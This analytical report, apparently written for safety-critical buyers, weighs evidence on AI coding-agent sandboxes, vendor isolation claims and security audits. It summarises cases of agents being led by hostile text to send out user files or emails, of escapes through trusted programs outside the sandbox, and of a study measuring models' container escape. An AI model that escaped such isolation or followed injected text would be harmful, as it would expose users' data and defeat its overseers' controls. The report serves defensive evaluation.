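The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says three vendors patched, while Google downgraded its two findings. The four products come from only three companies, so Google presumably also patched a different product. Pillar lists no fix for the two Antigravity findings. Google's reason was that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a project containing hostile text. That may justify a lower rating for a hobby project, but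 it would be a weaker reason where an agent reads strangers' text all day.

The vendors should have expected this, because NVIDIA's security testers had already warned about helper programs and settings outside the sandbox. The vendors' mechanisms may well have worked as their engineers intended, but perhaps nobody had asked which other programs would trust the agent's files.

The distributor could check in an afternoon which programs on its own host open the file where the agent's programs write their results. These might include a viewer on the engineer's screen or a backup service with wide permissions. A microVM around the agent would not protect the viewer or the backup service from what the file contains.

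### Anthropic's account of its own products

When a vendor publishes its failures, it can also usefully report what didn't fail. Anthropic writes that the established parts of its sandboxes have been dependable, namely the virtual machine software, gVisor, and seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a program can make of the kernel. The part that failed was a proxy Anthropic had built itself to control which internet addresses an agent could contact.

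An outside researcher showed that an agent in Anthropic's Cowork could send a user's files to an attacker. The proxy that checks outgoing traffic allowed the transfer because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work. Anthropic said that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It has since made the proxy check whose credentials a request carries as well as where it goes. Its engineers now treat each permitted address as permission to use everything that the address offers.

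Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project. The prompt itself worked, but between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which the program acted on a project's settings before showing the prompt. Anthropic fixed all three by making the program read those settings only after the user agrees to trust the project.

Isolation also caused a problem that Anthropic hadn't foreseen. Companies that installed Cowork found that their security tools could no longer monitor the agent, because the virtual machine that isolated it also blocked the tools. Administrators can fetch event logs afterwards, but this is slower than watching live. A team's isolation could therefore pass every test and still leave the team worse at noticing an attack.

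Anthropic has an interest in presenting its remaining defences as sound, so its admissions are stronger evidence than its reassurances. "Dependable" can only mean that Anthropic knows of no failure. Whether a defence holds also depends on who is inside it, as the escapes that Trail of Bits reported suggest.

Even so, the account agrees with the findings on AgentCore and the coding agents. In all three cases, the old and heavily tested mechanism mostly held, and the problems came from newer parts around it: a network rule, a proxy, or the order in which a program reads its settings. Vendors tend to describe a sandbox by naming its mechanism ("runs in a microVM"), but that is probably the part of the claim that least needs testing.

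### What the makers of four sandboxes promise

Vendors make bolder claims for products whose main purpose is isolation. *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for the Swiss security company Kudelski Security, compares four of these products: nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and NVIDIA's OpenShell.

Vendors' statements about isolation vary a good deal in how easily a tester could refute them. NVIDIA makes the firmest claim in its marketing for OpenShell, where it writes that "No agent can reach an unauthorized host." A single connection to an unauthorized host would disprove this. Yet the claim could be true of an agent that reaches the whole internet through an authorized host, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. According to a post on Docker's blog, readers can run autonomous agents "without worrying about host compromise". This claim specifies that the host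 is protected, but not against which adversary or in which version, so a tester would have to guess how hard to try.

The claim for nono is narrower. According to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), the Linux kernel enforces its limits, which last as long as the process they apply to. The project also gives safety-critical teams a useful warning. A copy of its introductory page describes the software as an early version that is "not yet security audited for production use."

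Vaughan (2026) reports second-hand measurements comparing five sandbox products, including Microsandbox. Code inside Microsandbox could read no details that identified the host, whereas code inside Daytona, which shares the host's kernel, could read ten. But unlike E2B and gVisor, Microsandbox did not filter the requests that can reach the kernel. This is not necessarily a flaw, because its design relies on the virtual machine for protection. The measurements cover how much each product exposes, and nobody tried to break out. Since they are also second-hand, they are more a reason to test a product than to trust it.

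### 295 advisories

Public records of flaws cover far more software than any one research team can. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned language models or related products. All the programming errors they found were of known kinds. The most common included letting outside text become part of a program or command, and loading untrusted data in a way that runs code.

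Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories by type of risk. They assigned 44% to the supply chain (flaws in components that others build on), 20% to agents with too much freedom to act, and 18% to prompt injection. More than a third received several labels, typically because hostile text, careless handling of the model's output and broad permissions together caused the harm.

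The flaws are familiar, which is moderately good news for testing because reviewers already know how to look for them. The Anthropic and AWS cases didn't require exotic attacks either. But the 295 advisories are not a count of failed sandboxes. Each advisory records a flaw in a package, and few packages come with an isolation guarantee that the flaw would break. Also, 33 of the 133 packages in the collection matched a keyword but were otherwise unrelated to language models.

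GitHub's records don't show whether a flaw involves a language model, so Shifat and colleagues had to sort the packages by hand. A team searching those records for flaws in its agent framework would have to do the same.

### Which results get published

Almost all of this evidence became public because something failed. Researchers rarely publish their unsuccessful attempts. Cohen and colleagues list seven findings but do not say how many boundaries they tried and could not cross, so readers cannot tell whether the seven came from ten attempts or a thousand.

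Disclosed flaws are also an unrepresentative sample of all flaws. Popular products attract more researchers and more bug reports, and Khan admits that LangGraph dominates his collection of incidents partly because it has the largest public tracker. Vendors also pay rewards for serious flaws, which encourages people to look for them. Going by Shifat and colleagues' figures for each package registry, about two-thirds of the advisories are rated high or critical, but that doesn't mean two-thirds of all flaws are that severe.

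The present record may, however, understate the number of flaws. Shifat and colleagues cite an earlier study of Python packages in which flaws often took more than three years to surface, and most agent frameworks are younger than that. If their flaws surface at a similar pace, only a fraction of them have been found so far.

Pillar, BeyondTrust and Palo Alto Networks also have a financial interest in their findings, because they sell products for the problems their researchers describe. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) opens a series about the security failures of coding agents, and each issue is to explain how Docker's own sandbox protects against them. The series is therefore unlikely to cover an escape from Docker Sandboxes.

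A commercial motive affects which failures a security company looks for and how alarming it makes them sound, but the failures that BeyondTrust and Pillar reported did happen. AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's result twice, and the makers of Cursor and Codex changed their software after Pillar's reports. Security companies' claims about how common such failures are, and about what would prevent them, deserve much more suspicion.

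Developers who test their own work are biased towards favourable results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a sandbox whose designers report that, in their own evaluation, it intercepted 100% of high-risk commands and reversed 100% of the actions it had to undo. Perfect scores usually mean that the test included only cases the designers had anticipated.

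Khan's study avoids some of these problems. He chose frameworks to cover different designs, fixed the criteria beforehand, and published the controls that worked beside those that didn't. His "five out of five" has a real denominator, but it is small and counts approval controls.

### What a failure rate would require

To estimate how likely it is that a new version's isolation guarantee is false, a team would need a list of such guarantees, each tied to a version and a configuration, and a random selection from that list. Testers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure, spend similar effort on each product, and publish every result, including the unremarkable ones.

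Many vendors never state a guarantee precise enough to test. Willison complains that sandbox products "are rarely thoroughly documented", which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. A tester can fill in the missing details, but the vendor can then reply, as AWS did, that the product works as expected.

The effort put into testing matters as much as selection. An isolation boundary that survives two days of testing may fail in the third week, or against a stronger model next year. A failure rate therefore applies only to a given adversary with a given amount of time.

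The sample would also have to be fairly large. Suppose testers examine *n* guarantees drawn at random. If a fraction *p* of all the guarantees are false, the chance that every tested one holds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 guarantees, this chance falls to 5% only when *p* is about 0.095. Thirty clean results would therefore still be compatible with nearly one guarantee in ten being false, which would hardly reassure a safety-critical team.

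None of the studies above gives such a rate. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) does report rates for a defined sample, and found that 17% of the agent projects it examined had no isolation and 40% kept no record of security events. But it counts whether a project has a sandbox, not whether the sandbox works. Khan's method could be applied to isolation by writing down a promise, building the smallest program that would break it, and running that program on every product in the sample. This would work well for some promises, such as "code cannot reach the network", but not for a promise to resist attackers who invent new methods.

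### How much an untested claim is worth

The first premise can do without a failure rate. It requires only that a vendor's statement does little to separate sandboxes that hold from sandboxes that don't. In terms of probability,

odds that it holds, given the claim = odds before the claim × P(claim | it holds) / P(claim | it fails).

If vendors advertise isolation about equally often whether or not a sandbox holds, the claim should barely change a team's confidence in the sandbox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vendors advertise isolation for 95% of the sandboxes that hold and 90% of those that fail. A team that thought a sandbox was 50% likely to hold would then raise its estimate to about 51% after reading the claim.

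The true numbers are unknown, but the second is plausibly high for broad claims. Vendors mostly believe what they write, and an engineer who has missed a gap in a sandbox will describe it in the same words as an engineer whose sandbox has no gaps. AWS evidently did not know that researchers would refute "complete isolation", or it would have changed the wording sooner than it did.

Detailed vendor claims should count for more than vague ones. A vendor that states what it protects, against whom and with what exceptions has had to think about each, and is more likely to find a gap while writing. It also runs a greater risk of being proved wrong, because outsiders can check every line. Anthropic's account of its failures is an example, and nono's warning that nobody had audited it is a lesser one.

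The first premise is therefore fairly well supported in the distributor's case. Its vendor has promised only "isolated execution", a vaguer claim than AWS made about AgentCore. The premise would be weaker for a narrow claim about an old mechanism, such as "generated code runs in a Firecracker microVM". The distributor could reasonably accept that claim and spend its testing time on the network path and on whatever opens the agent's files.

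## What makes a security review independent, and what it can find

The electricity distributor has a vendor's promise of "isolated execution" and little reason to rely on it. The second premise of the case for waiting is that an independent review would find enough of the gaps between that promise and what the software does. But independence comes in degrees, and a vendor can call a review independent while controlling what the reviewers look at and who reads the result.

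### Five questions about who controls a review

A buyer who is handed a review can ask:

1. Who paid for it?
2. Who decided what the reviewers would examine?
3. What access did the reviewers have to the source code, the developers and a running system?
4. Who could publish the results, and when?
5. Who decided which flaws to fix?

The table gives typical answers for five arrangements, though a contract can change many of them. A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's products to find flaws.

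| Review | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Access | Who may publish | Who decides on fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's internal red team | Vendor | Vendor | Everything | Vendor | Vendor |
| Audit the vendor pays for | Vendor | Vendor and auditor | Usually source code and developers | Usually the vendor | Vendor |
| Audit the buyer pays for | Buyer | Buyer, within the licence terms | The buyer's installation, and source code if it is open or the vendor agrees | Depends on the contract | Vendor |
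| Unpaid outside research | The researchers or their employer | The researchers | Whatever any user can get | The researchers, usually after giving the vendor time | Vendor |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The institute, often by agreement with the vendor | Depends on the vendor's cooperation or the institute's legal powers | The institute, within the same agreement | Vendor, unless a regulator can order a fix |

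The internal red team is the least independent of these and often the best informed. Its members can ask the engineer who wrote a piece of code what it is for, whereas an outside researcher may need days to work that out. Independence makes a result more credible without making the reviewers better at finding flaws.

Payment causes the most obvious conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, treats a client's money as a problem once an observer could reasonably think it threatens the auditor's independence. Keeping the fee small doesn't remove the conflict, because the auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on a favourable result. The field is also short of experts, and many of them hold shares in the companies that need auditing.

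Some open-source projects deal with this by separating the roles. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) supports open-source software for running programs on clusters of servers. Its *Inspektor Gadget results from the first security audit* (2026) describes an audit of one of its monitoring tools. CNCF paid for the audit, the non-profit Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) coordinated it, and the security company Shielder did the work. Shielder therefore didn't have to please the tool's developers to get its next contract. But CNCF isn't disinterested, because it wants its own projects to do well. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is further removed from the software whose audits it funds. It paid for 7ASecurity's (2026) audit of Incus, which manages containers and virtual machines.

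A reviewer's right to publish may matter more than who funds the review. AWS controlled the repair of the gap in AgentCore, but BeyondTrust could publish its findings, and the fix came 30 days later. The order of events doesn't prove that publication caused the fix, but an auditor bound by a confidentiality clause could not have applied that pressure.

Auditors often hold a report back until the developers have dealt with its findings, as X41 D-Sec did in *Security Audit of CRI-O Runtime* (2026). A short delay protects users from attackers who read the report, but buyers face the risk that a vendor can delay publication forever. Some organisations do publish criticism of themselves. In *Open Sourcing runc Security Audit*, Scavarda Perrin (2020) released a report on behalf of the body that oversees the container program runc, whose auditors had called the project's handling of a serious flaw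 "subpar".

The vendor decides on fixes in every row of the table, so somebody has to give it a reason to make them. CNCF does this by making a successful audit and the repairs that follow crucial to earning its top maturity rating. OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026) lists 112 findings. Developers fixed all 38 that auditors rated medium or worse, and 95% of the rest. A commercial buyer can apply cruder pressure by refusing the new version until the vendor has repaired it. One distributor probably can't persuade a large vendor this way, but several utilities acting together might.

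### Four kinds of examination

Even an independent review may not examine the isolation guarantee, because "independent security review" can refer to at least four activities.

In a source-code audit, reviewers read the program, usually with the help of tools that search for suspicious patterns. They can find a flaw in a rarely used function that no outside test would have reached. An audit examines an isolation guarantee only if its scope includes the code that enforces the boundary, and an audit of an agent framework may not include that code. If a framework runs its programs in Docker containers, an audit of the framework alone will cover the code that passes the programs to Docker but not the containers themselves.

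In a penetration test, reviewers attack a running system for a fixed time. An escape from the sandbox proves that the boundary failed, but a test without one is harder to interpret because the reviewers may have spent their time elsewhere, for example on the login page. A buyer needs to know whether the reviewers tried to escape the sandbox, and for how long.

In a boundary test, testers use the buyer's configuration and attempt whatever each line of the guarantee forbids. The distributor could put version 4.0 on a spare host, with the same containers and settings as in the control room and a dummy network in place of the real one. Testers would then run programs that try to reach that network and watch from outside for any traffic. BeyondTrust tested AgentCore in much this way. This is the only one of the four activities that always addresses the guarantee. The distributor's own engineers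 could do some of the testing, although the operations department wants the upgrade and so has a mild interest in seeing it pass.

Testing the buyer's configuration also prevents a common dispute over whether the tested settings match those in use. Over two weeks, twenty researchers attacked six agents built with OpenClaw and reported serious failures. OpenClaw objected that this was not its default setup, because the researchers had turned off the guardrails, given the agents broad control of the machine and used no sandbox. The objection may be fair, but a buyer who uses the default settings still has little information about whether those settings are safe.

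Process certification gives the least direct evidence that isolation works. SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates mainly concern how a company manages its security or its AI systems, such as who may change the software and how staff respond to incidents. A company could satisfy an assessor without anyone having tried to break out of its sandbox. AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, may deal more directly with the product. According to Prediction Guard's *AI agent sandbox best practices*, one AIUC-1 requirement asks for code or configuration as evidence that the product checks its answers against sources. Prediction Guard, which sells controls for agents, also links microVM isolation to AIUC-1's security requirements, but it calls the link illustrative and tells readers to check the standard's own text. A buyer who receives any such certificate should ask which document describes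 an attempt to break out of the sandbox.

### Published audits of the software beneath the frameworks

Many sandboxes rely on the same open-source container and virtual machine programs. Outside companies have audited several of these programs, but the audits are fairly small.

CRI-O starts and supervises containers on the machines of a Kubernetes cluster. Three senior reviewers from X41 D-Sec audited it (Schloegl, Mayr and colleagues, *Source Code Audit on CRI-O Runtime*, 2025). KubeVirt runs virtual machines on such clusters, and two auditors from the French company Quarkslab reviewed it (CNCF, *KubeVirt undergoes OSTIF security audit*, 2025). runc does the low-level work of creating a container, and seven people from the Berlin company Cure53 assessed it (Heiderich, Wege and colleagues, *Security-Review Report runc 11.-12.2019*, 2019).

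| Software and date | Effort | Findings | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, late 2019 | 18 person-days | 1 high-severity flaw, which an outsider found | Only a few days spent on reading code |
| KubeVirt, early 2025 | 2 auditors over 37 days | 15 with security impact, 1 of them high | Core virtualisation components only |
| CRI-O, late 2025 | 20 person-days | No vulnerabilities, 2 informational notes | Outside components checked only for known flaws |

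CRI-O has about 60,000 lines of code. To read all of it, each reviewer would have had to cover 3,000 lines a day, or one line every ten seconds, which is too fast to read security-critical code carefully. Schloegl and colleagues used automated tools and concentrated on the parts that set up the sandbox, which seems sensible. They consider the time sufficient for good coverage of the agreed scope, but write that further weaknesses can practically never be ruled out.

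CRI-O's developers told the reviewers that it provides no explicit security guarantees. They intend for a container without special privileges to be unable to influence or learn anything about other containers or the host. This is close to an isolation guarantee, since it specifies what is confined and what is protected. But the developers explained this intention at a meeting and had never promised it to users. Without that conversation, the reviewers would have had to guess what would count as a failure.

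The KubeVirt auditors began by writing their own threat model, a description of who might attack the system, how, and through which parts. They discussed it with the developers before looking for flaws. This seems a good way to divide the work, because the developers know the system best while the auditors still decide which questions to ask. Kirov and Rolland, two of the auditors, add that they also compared the specification with the program and used fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs to see whether it misbehaves.

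More money would help, but only up to a point. In Help Net Security's *Kubernetes security matures*, the organisers of the first Kubernetes audit write that no budget would have allowed a complete review in one go. They aimed partly to make the next audit faster, and published their threat model and their method of choosing auditors. CRI-O has already benefited from a repeat audit. CNCF's *CRI-O completes second OSTIF audit* (2026) reports that the reviewers checked whether an attack from an earlier audit still worked and found that it didn't.

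OSTIF puts 2025 spending on CNCF projects at over $500,000, with 13 audits complete or in progress. That suggests very roughly $40,000 per audit, which an electricity distributor could probably afford. The distributor would still need the vendor's permission to read a closed product's code.

Commissioned and published audits of agent frameworks themselves seem to be rarer. Trail of Bits audited Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI assistant, and showed that hostile text could lead the assistant to send a user's private emails to an attacker. This is a valuable result about prompt injection, but it reveals little about code isolation because the assistant was using access it legitimately had. CertiK's *OpenClaw security report* is more relevant to isolation. Among other things, it advises developers to make sure that the sandbox covers every route by which a program can run, not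 just the main one. Pillar's findings about trusted programs outside the sandbox support this advice.

Government institutes have so far measured how capable AI models are as attackers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative study, cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network. Such results help a buyer judge how strong an adversary the isolation boundary might have to withstand, but they don't show whether a particular framework would withstand it.

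### A favourable verdict on runc, and what came later

Docker, Podman and Kubernetes all use runc by default. If the distributor's framework runs code in ordinary containers, runc probably sets up the boundary between that code and the control-room host.

CNCF had commissioned a high-level assessment of runc from Cure53 in 2019. About half of it covered areas such as documentation, testing and the handling of flaw reports. Heiderich and colleagues described the code review as "a brief rather than an in-depth inspection", meant to show whether a longer one was worthwhile. They concluded that runc was "mature and safe" and recommended its continued large-scale use.

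The developers had asked the auditors to look especially for ways to escape a container through its file system. The auditors found none. But the discussion of this search led Leopold Schabel, who was not on the team, to find a high-severity flaw in the same area during the same weeks. The auditors reproduced the flaw, and it is the only vulnerability in their report.

In November 2025, runc's developers disclosed three more high-severity flaws. As CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains, each could let code break out of its container, and all three concerned the protection of certain sensitive system files, as Schabel's flaw had. The people credited include engineers at Huawei, Docker and SUSE, and none of the three discoveries is credited to an audit. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025) lists all versions up to 1.2.7 as affected by one of the flaws. That range includes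 the version Cure53 examined, although not every old release in such a range has necessarily been tested.

The 2019 auditors partly identified the problem. They warned that runc's general way of handling file locations was unsafe and recommended replacing it. The verdict alone gave teams no reason to put a virtual machine around their containers, but a team that read the warning could have done so years before the 2025 disclosures.

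The CRI-O audit also shows that a favourable summary can leave out serious flaws. CRI-O depends on runc, the program that creates the containers, and three serious flaws in runc became public on 5 November 2025, during an audit that ran from 27 October to 10 November. The reviewers found that CRI-O used a vulnerable version of runc, but they did not have time to establish whether anyone could exploit the flaws through CRI-O. They therefore recorded the flaws in an informational note, with an urgent recommendation to update, and the summary page gives the total number of issues as zero. If the audit had ended a week earlier, the report would presumably not have mentioned the flaws at all.

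The total of zero was defensible because the scope was only CRI-O's own code. But a buyer wants to know whether code can get out of the container, and that depends on CRI-O, runc and the kernel together. Schloegl and colleagues noticed a related weakness in CRI-O's code, which does little checking of the values it receives and relies on other components to reject bad ones. If the developers of those components rely on CRI-O to do the same, separate audits of each component could all find no problems.

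### How much reviewers miss

The share of flaws that an audit finds is hard to measure because nobody knows the total. A partial solution is to have two teams examine the same code without talking to each other. Suppose team B finds ten flaws and team A finds six of the same ones. Team A's detection rate is then about 60%, at least for the kind of flaw that B finds. Its rate for all flaws is probably lower, because flaws that are easy for one team to find tend to be easy for the other, and flaws that both miss aren't counted.

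runc offers an accidental and very small version of this. In late 2019, Cure53's team found none of the one flaw that Schabel found, in an area where both were looking. One flaw is far too few for a rate. Another company has since or previously examined the same program by a different method: Ada Logics' *Umoci and RunC fuzzing report* describes fuzzers that cover runc's whole code base and keep running after the project ended. They mainly look for inputs that crash a program. The 2025 flaws involve missing checks and no crash, so fuzzers of this kind could run for years without finding them. Two reviews add most when their methods differ, but even then both may be blind to the same flaw.

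More systematic evidence exists for ordinary code review, in which developers read each other's changes before accepting them. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an experiment in which several developers missed a well-known and easily detected vulnerability. When the researchers told other developers that the code contained a vulnerability, a significant portion of them found it. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a vulnerability with reviews that missed one. *SeRe* (2026), which summarises this research, lists time spent, reviewer experience and code complexity among the factors that make a difference. It also cites a study of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers hardly mattered.

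Paid auditors should miss fewer flaws than the developers did, because they look for flaws all day, whereas only 1% of the review comments in one study of Chromium, the browser project, were about security. The developers' miss rates therefore don't apply to auditors, though the effect of knowing what to look for probably does. A reviewer can learn which failure would matter from a six-part guarantee, but not from the phrase "isolated execution". The distributor could therefore improve its review at no cost by sending the reviewers the completed table from its exchange with the vendor.

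The kinds of flaw that developers overlook are more worrying. *SeRe* cites research in which reviewers often flagged timing errors but often missed flaws that let outside text become part of a command or a web page. Shifat and colleagues found that such flaws are among the most common in software built around language models. Automated tools can help find them, but somebody has to read the warnings, and in one study that *SeRe* describes, 76% of the warnings from a combination of tools were irrelevant.

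### What a clean report is worth

To calculate the value of a review, suppose that 30% of isolation guarantees are false, that a review detects a false one 70% of the time, and that it never flags a guarantee that holds. These figures are assumptions, and the 70% in particular doesn't come from measurements of real audits.

Of 100 guarantees, 30 are then false. The reviewers catch 21 of these and miss 9. The 70 true guarantees also receive clean reports, so there are 79 clean reports, and 9 of them are wrong. In general, if *f* is the chance that a guarantee is false and *d* is the chance that a review detects this,

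P(false | clean report) = *f*(1 − *d*) / (*f*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *f*) = 0.09 / 0.79 ≈ 0.11.

The clean report lowers the chance of a false guarantee from 30% to about 11%, so about one clean report in nine would still be wrong. The vendor's claim alone lowered that chance much less in the earlier example.

A narrow scope sharply lowers a review's detection rate. Suppose the reviewers examine only half of the places where the guarantee could fail, such as the host's files but not the network. If each false guarantee has a single flaw that is equally likely to be in either half, the detection rate falls from 70% to 35%.

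| Review of 100 guarantees, 30 of them false | False ones caught | False ones missed | Chance that a clean report is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scope, finds 70% | 21 | 9 | 11% |
| Half the scope, finds 70% of what is there | 10.5 | 19.5 | 22% |
| Half the scope, finds everything there | 15 | 15 | 18% |
| A fifth of the scope, finds 70% of what is there | 4.2 | 25.8 | 27% |

A flawless reviewer who examines half of a system does worse than a fallible one who examines all of it. If the distributor has to choose between a famous security company that will examine only the framework's code and a lesser-known one that will test the whole path from the generated program to the control-room network, it should probably choose the lesser-known one. If a guarantee fails in several places at once, the failure is easier to catch, even in a narrower review. But the parts of a system rarely carry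 equal risk, and for the distributor most of the danger lies in the network path.

Control over publication has an effect of similar size, even if every auditor is honest. If a vendor commissions two full-scope audits and publishes only the more flattering report, a false guarantee gets a clean public report unless both teams catch it. The chance that both do is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so 15.3 of the 30 false guarantees get a clean public report, and 18% of such reports are wrong. A buyer can guard against this by asking the vendor in writing for every audit of the version, including unpublished ones.

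A second audit does help if the vendor has to show both reports. Two clean results would leave a 4% chance that the guarantee is false, if the second team is as likely to catch the flaws the first team missed as any others. That assumption is optimistic, because the flaws that survive a first audit are harder to find. If the second team catches only a fifth of them, the second audit lowers the chance only from 11% to 9%. Money for a second audit is therefore better spent on a different method or a different part of the system than on a repeat.

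### Whether a clean report makes teams careless

One objection to requiring reviews is that people relax after a good result. KubeVirt's *Announcing the results of our Security Audit* calls having a project audited "both nerve-inducing and extremely comforting". A reassured team may give its agent broader permissions or stop watching the logs, which increases the harm a hidden flaw can do.

Of the same 100 guarantees, teams without a review rely on 30 false ones. With a full-scope review, they rely on 9, assuming that they drop or repair the 21 that the reviewers catch. The review does more harm than good if its reassurance leads teams to put more than about 3.3 times as much at stake behind the boundary (30 divided by 9). With half the scope, the threshold is only about 1.5. Teams can easily exceed that, for example by connecting an agent to a second substation network after a review that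 didn't cover that network.

The objection depends on teams without a review staying cautious, which is doubtful. Unit 42 observed that the word "sandbox" alone already makes many teams careless, so a review may add less false confidence than the objection implies, and may even remove some. Auditors also state their limits. Schloegl and colleagues write that they make "no claim for full coverage", but the statement is in a section on rating methods that few managers will read, while the zero is on the summary page.

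The distributor can limit the danger by deciding before the review what a clean report will permit. It might agree that a clean boundary test allows version 4.0 to run on the host in the tested configuration, and that any wider network access or power to issue switching orders needs a separate decision. The owner of the safety case would then record the result as "three testers tried for five days to reach the control-room network from generated code and failed", along with the version and settings. This wording is less reassuring than "independently audited", but it is much harder to misread as covering something the testers never tried.

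## How long a review stays valid

The third premise of the case for waiting is that a review's result still applies to what the team deploys. A review covers one version of the framework, one configuration, one set of underlying components and one assumed attacker. A change in any of these can invalidate the result, and sometimes the change happens without the distributor deciding to make it.

Suppose the distributor's reviewers tested version 4.0 in a microVM with no network device, and spent five days failing to reach the control-room network.

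The vendor then releases 4.1, which adds another tool for running commands. This tool doesn't use the microVM, and the reviewers never saw it. Version numbers give little warning of such additions. In February 2026, OpenAI released version 0.8.4 of its Agents SDK, one day after 0.8.3. The new version added a tool that runs shell commands in a hosted container, although a change in the last digit usually signals a small fix.

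The configuration can change while the software stays the same. For example, an engineer might give the microVM a network device during a storm because copying alarms in as a file is slow, and the review's result would no longer describe the system. An upgrade can also change default settings. In version 0.6.0, OpenAI switched on a new way to hand a conversation from one agent to another, and about two months later, in 0.7.0, it switched this off by default. That setting is unrelated to isolation, but a vendor could reverse an isolation default in the same way.

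Dependencies are the other software that a framework needs to run. If a disk fails and the distributor reinstalls version 4.0, the installer may fetch newer dependencies than the ones the reviewers tested. OpenAI's SDK requires 13 other packages and LangGraph requires six. Both frameworks specify ranges of acceptable versions, so two installations of the same release made a month apart can run different code.

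After any of these changes, the distributor again lacks a valid independent review of at least the part of the boundary that the change affects. The change itself is not evidence that the boundary has failed.

### A new model behind the same boundary

The assumed attacker can also change when the model does. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that container isolation depends on correct configuration and on the capability of the model inside. A newer model has since saturated the study's public test.

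Replacing the model can invalidate a review even if the framework's code is unchanged. A software team may treat this as routine, since it often means editing one name in a settings file. If the distributor rents its model from a provider that updates it under the same name, the change may not appear in the distributor's records.

How long a review's findings stay valid depends on the evidence behind them. Moon and Varshney's proof holds for any model, as long as its assumptions hold. The lack of a network device is also a fairly lasting obstacle, although a strong enough model might find a flaw in the software that runs the microVM. A test in which the reviewers let the distributor's current model try to escape is the least durable evidence, because its result applies only to that model.

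Keeping the old model solves only part of the problem, because attackers become more capable even if the distributor changes nothing. Someone who can write into the alarm records may have better tools than the distributor, including a newer model, and may only need the distributor's agent to run what they have prepared.

### Release pace

OpenAI (2026) released 83 versions of its Agents SDK between 4 December 2025 and 24 November 2026. According to LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026), LangGraph had 42 stable releases in nearly the same period. Of the audits described earlier, the one of CRI-O took two weeks and the one of KubeVirt took 37 days, not counting the time needed to agree a contract.

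| | OpenAI Agents SDK | LangGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 83 | 42 |
| Median gap | 2.5 days | 6 days |
| Mean gap | 4.3 days | 8.4 days |
| Longest gap | 34 days | 41 days |
| Gaps of at least 14 days | 5 of 82 | 8 of 41 |
| Gaps of at least 37 days | None | 1 of 41 |

Even if reviewers had started on the day of a release, they would rarely have finished before the next one. At its average pace, OpenAI would release three more versions of its SDK during a two-week review and eight or nine during a 37-day review.

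The pace of releases varies. OpenAI released 15 versions of its SDK in March 2026 but only two in October, perhaps because the SDK is maturing. LangGraph's stable releases rose from five in March to seven in October. Two frameworks are also too few to generalize from.

A team can skip releases, but its next upgrade will still include their changes. A distributor that upgraded OpenAI's SDK once a quarter would take on the changes from about 20 releases at once.

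### Pinning the reviewed version

The simplest remedy is to pin the version, so that the installer uses exactly the release that the reviewers tested. The distributor has to pin the dependencies as well. OpenAI's page on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages, lists a checksum for each file of a release. A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents, and an installer can reject any file whose checksum doesn't match. A match only establishes that the file is the same one. According to a notice on that page, PyPI distributes packages and does not audit them.

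Pinning also can't freeze software that runs on someone else's computers. OpenAI's SDK can use a hosted sandbox, which the hosting company can change at any time without a new SDK release. A rented model can change in the same way. Pinned versions miss security fixes too, so the distributor still has to update them from time to time.

### How Common Criteria handles a changed product

Makers of security products have had this problem for decades. Common Criteria is an international standard under which a laboratory evaluates a product against its stated security claims and a national body issues a certificate. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) contains the rules for what happens when the certified product changes. (There is a newer edition from 2024, on which CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025) bases the Swedish procedure, so some details may have moved on.)

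The developer compares the changed product with the certified one and works out which parts of the original evidence the change affects, such as the design documents, test results or analysis of weaknesses. It reports this to the national body, which decides whether the change is minor or major.

After a minor change, the certificate extends to the new version, usually without laboratory testing. This is called maintenance, and it is generally possible for up to two years after certification. A major change requires re-evaluation, in which the laboratory tests the product again but reuses its earlier results for the parts that haven't changed. If the product is unchanged but attacks have improved, the certificate holder can ask for a re-assessment. The laboratory then updates its analysis of the product's weaknesses and may attack the product again.

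The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it counts as minor or major. CCDB points out that a change to a very small part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance, while a widespread change may have none. Minor changes can also add up to a major one, so Japan's IPA tells developers to check each new version against the one originally certified as well as against the last one. This is essential for a framework with 83 releases in a year, because each release could look harmless even when the changes together are major.

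The EU's version of these rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), classes a change as minor if it does not adversely affect the assurance behind the certificate, and major if it "may" do so. A change whose effect nobody can determine is therefore major, which seems the right default for a safety-critical team too. The regulation also counts a change that repairs an exploitable vulnerability as major. This makes sense because the repair touches the code that failed, but it means that the most urgent updates need the most work. Another part of the EU rules, which Lexaris reproduces, reduces this work by allowing patches under a process that the evaluators have assessed in advance.

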